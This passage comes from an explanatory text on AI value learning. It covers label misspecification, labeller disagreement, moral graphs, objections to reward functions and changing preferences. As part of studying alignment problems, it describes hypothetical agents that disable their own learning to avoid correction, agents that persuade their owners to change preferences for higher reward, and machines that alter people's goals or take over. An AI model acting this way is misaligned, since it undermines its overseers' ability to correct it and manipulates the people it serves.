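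The labels also cover only the situations the labeller thought of or happened to see. Soares retells a well-known machine learning story about a program trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without came from a sunny one, so the program learned to recognise the weather. It did well on held-out photographs from the same collection but badly on new ones.

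The same thing could happen with values. Suppose the labels give high scores to happy people and low scores to suffering ones. Everything in the data that smiles and says it is happy is a living person, so the labels don't show whether the smile or the person matters. A machine that learned to value the smile might build mechanical figures that imitate happiness, because nobody would have thought to include such figures in the training data with a low score.

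A careful system could look for features that never vary in the labelled data and ask about them, but Soares points out that there are far too many. The system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether brains matter until long after its programmers had lost interest.

Labels also depend on how the system describes the world. In another of Soares's examples, programmers want a machine to make diamond, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a model of physics with protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic "atoms", it has to work out what the labels refer to. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. Ideas such as "friend" or "fair" would be harder to translate than "carbon atom".

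New labels could correct many of these mistakes if the machine still learns from them. But if it already rates mechanical smiles highly and can predict that more labels would lower that rating, it may conclude that removing its own learning mechanism is the best available action. Soares calls the property that would prevent this "corrigibility" and reports that no complete proposal for it exists.

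### When labellers disagree

A machine that serves many people also has to combine their labels. Most methods that minimise squared error do this by averaging. Suppose one person labels a state-action pair 0 because they think the action is worthless, and another labels it 1 because they think it is as good as possible. The value with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which rates the action as middling, although neither person thinks it is.

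Suppose two people own the agent in the two-room world. One gives a 1 for staying in A, the other gives a 1 for staying in B, and both give 0 to everything else. Averaging their labels can lead to behaviour that one of them would reject entirely.

| Pair | First owner | Second owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

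These averages are the same four numbers that came from the labeller whose camera couldn't distinguish the rooms. Someone who sees only the averages can't tell whether one person was unsure or two people were certain and disagreed.

An agent that starts in A and maximises the owners' average return stays there forever, so the first owner gets a return of 10 and the second gets 0. If the agent stayed in A for six steps and then moved to B for good, the first would get about 4.7 and the second about 4.8. Many people would think this fairer, but the agent rejects it because the average is 4.7 instead of 5.

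The result also depends on how each person uses the scale. If the second owner writes 2 instead of 1, her ranking of policies doesn't change, but the average reward for staying in B doubles to 1. Moving to B now returns 9 and staying in A returns 5, so the agent moves. An owner who realises this has a reason to exaggerate.

Keeping each person's labels separate keeps their disagreements visible, but someone still has to choose a rule for settling them. Maximising total reward, protecting whoever does worst and taking turns can each lead to a different policy. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that a highly capable AI should not have a utility function. These theorems arise when a system has to pursue several objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

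Some people label the same action differently because the state omits a relevant detail, not because they disagree more deeply. For example, two people who score "tell the patient everything" differently may be imagining different patients, and might give the same label if the state recorded whether the patient had asked to know. Averaging their labels hides this kind of disagreement, but adding detail to the state can resolve it.

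### A graph of values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find the reasons behind such disagreements. They asked people how a chatbot should answer contentious questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. A language model then asked each participant what they would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation, and summarised the answers on a card describing a value. Two people who wanted opposite answers could turn out to care about the same things.

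Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other in a given context would have become wiser. These judgements form a moral graph. Each node is a value, not a state-action pair as in TRAIN, and a link from one value to another means that participants considered the second wiser in that context.

TRAIN gives a node between two conflicting labels an intermediate number. The moral graph instead keeps conflicting values separate, with links showing which one people tend to prefer after considering both. A minority view can rank highest if people who held other views recognise it as wiser.

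A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three intentionally divisive questions. About 89% said it represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, though no one had designated these people as experts.

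The results on how people felt about the process are encouraging, but they don't show that the values at the top were wiser. The language model's interviews and summaries may also have shaped the answers. The paper covers collecting and reconciling values, but leaves training a model on the graph for later. A value such as "help her find her own answer" doesn't give a number for each possible reply, so someone would still need to judge which replies express it, quite possibly by giving them reward labels.

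### Objections to reward as a model of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all. It objects to three common beliefs: that preferences represent values adequately, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore be aligned with people's preferences.

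One of their objections is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Philosophers often illustrate this with a choice between two careers. Suppose someone thinks that neither medicine nor music would be better for her. She may well still think so if medicine paid slightly more. No assignment of numbers can represent both judgments. The first requires medicine and music to have equal numbers, and the higher salary would then give medicine a higher number than music.

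A labeller who has to score several careers will do so even if she has no ranking of them, and the machine will then have a definite ranking. More labels can't correct this, because a reward function always ranks any two courses of action or scores them exactly equal. One could keep several reward functions and act only when they all agree, but the machine would then need another rule for cases where they disagree.

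Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them. Two people may give a cruel joke the same low score, one because it hurts someone and the other because it isn't funny, so they will disagree about a cruel joke that is funny. With enough varied labels, a reward model might learn to predict both people correctly, but it would have no record of their reasons, which matter when someone wants to dispute the result or revise it.

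"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A good medical assistant, for example, would follow standards of medical practice instead of maximising one patient's preferences. This approach does not require inferring anyone's complete set of values, but it moves much of the difficulty into the negotiation, because people will disagree about the standards too.

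These objections are much stronger against ambitious value learning than against narrow tasks. Assigning a number to each state-action pair is a reasonable way to specify that a gripper should touch a handle without hitting anything, whatever the right theory of human values may be. Even a role-based system would need a way to judge whether particular actions met its standards, and inferred rewards could help.

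### Preferences that change

Using a reward function fitted to last year's labels also assumes that people still want the same things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences change and the AI system can influence how they change. It extends the Markov decision process to include the person's current reward function, which the agent's actions can alter.

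Suppose the owner of the two-room world wants the agent in B, and it starts in A. Moving to B gives a return of 9. But the agent can instead spend one step persuading her to want it in A so strongly that she gives each further step there a 2. The return is then 0.9 × 20 = 18. An agent that maximises the scores she gives at the time will therefore persuade her, even though this is worth 0 by the standards she had at the start.

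Always using her original reward function would remove the incentive, but the agent would then ignore any change of mind, even if she came to prefer A for a good reason, such as learning something about B. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned agent should do when preferences can change. They find that each either risks encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or makes the agent too cautious to be useful.

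Armstrong and Mindermann show that uncertainty about a person's values may not protect her from this kind of influence. Suppose she is living as well as she can by her own standards, with a return of 5. A machine could change her behaviour so that she pursues a much easier goal. By the new goal's standards her return would be 10, and by her own it would be 4.98. If the machine thinks there is even a 1% chance that the new goal would be her real one after the change, it expects

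0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.98 ≈ 5.03

and prefers to change her. When people make mistakes, the machine has a further reason to take over, because it could make them better at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination, which would explain what is wrong with this.

A system that learns from people can't follow a rule against all influence on them because, as Soares points out, even asking the operator a question affects her. A better rule might allow changes that she would approve of after learning more and thinking longer, but the machine would then have to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Her labels are a poor test of this because she has to hear an argument before she can label it, and if it is invalid but persuasive enough, she will label it valid.
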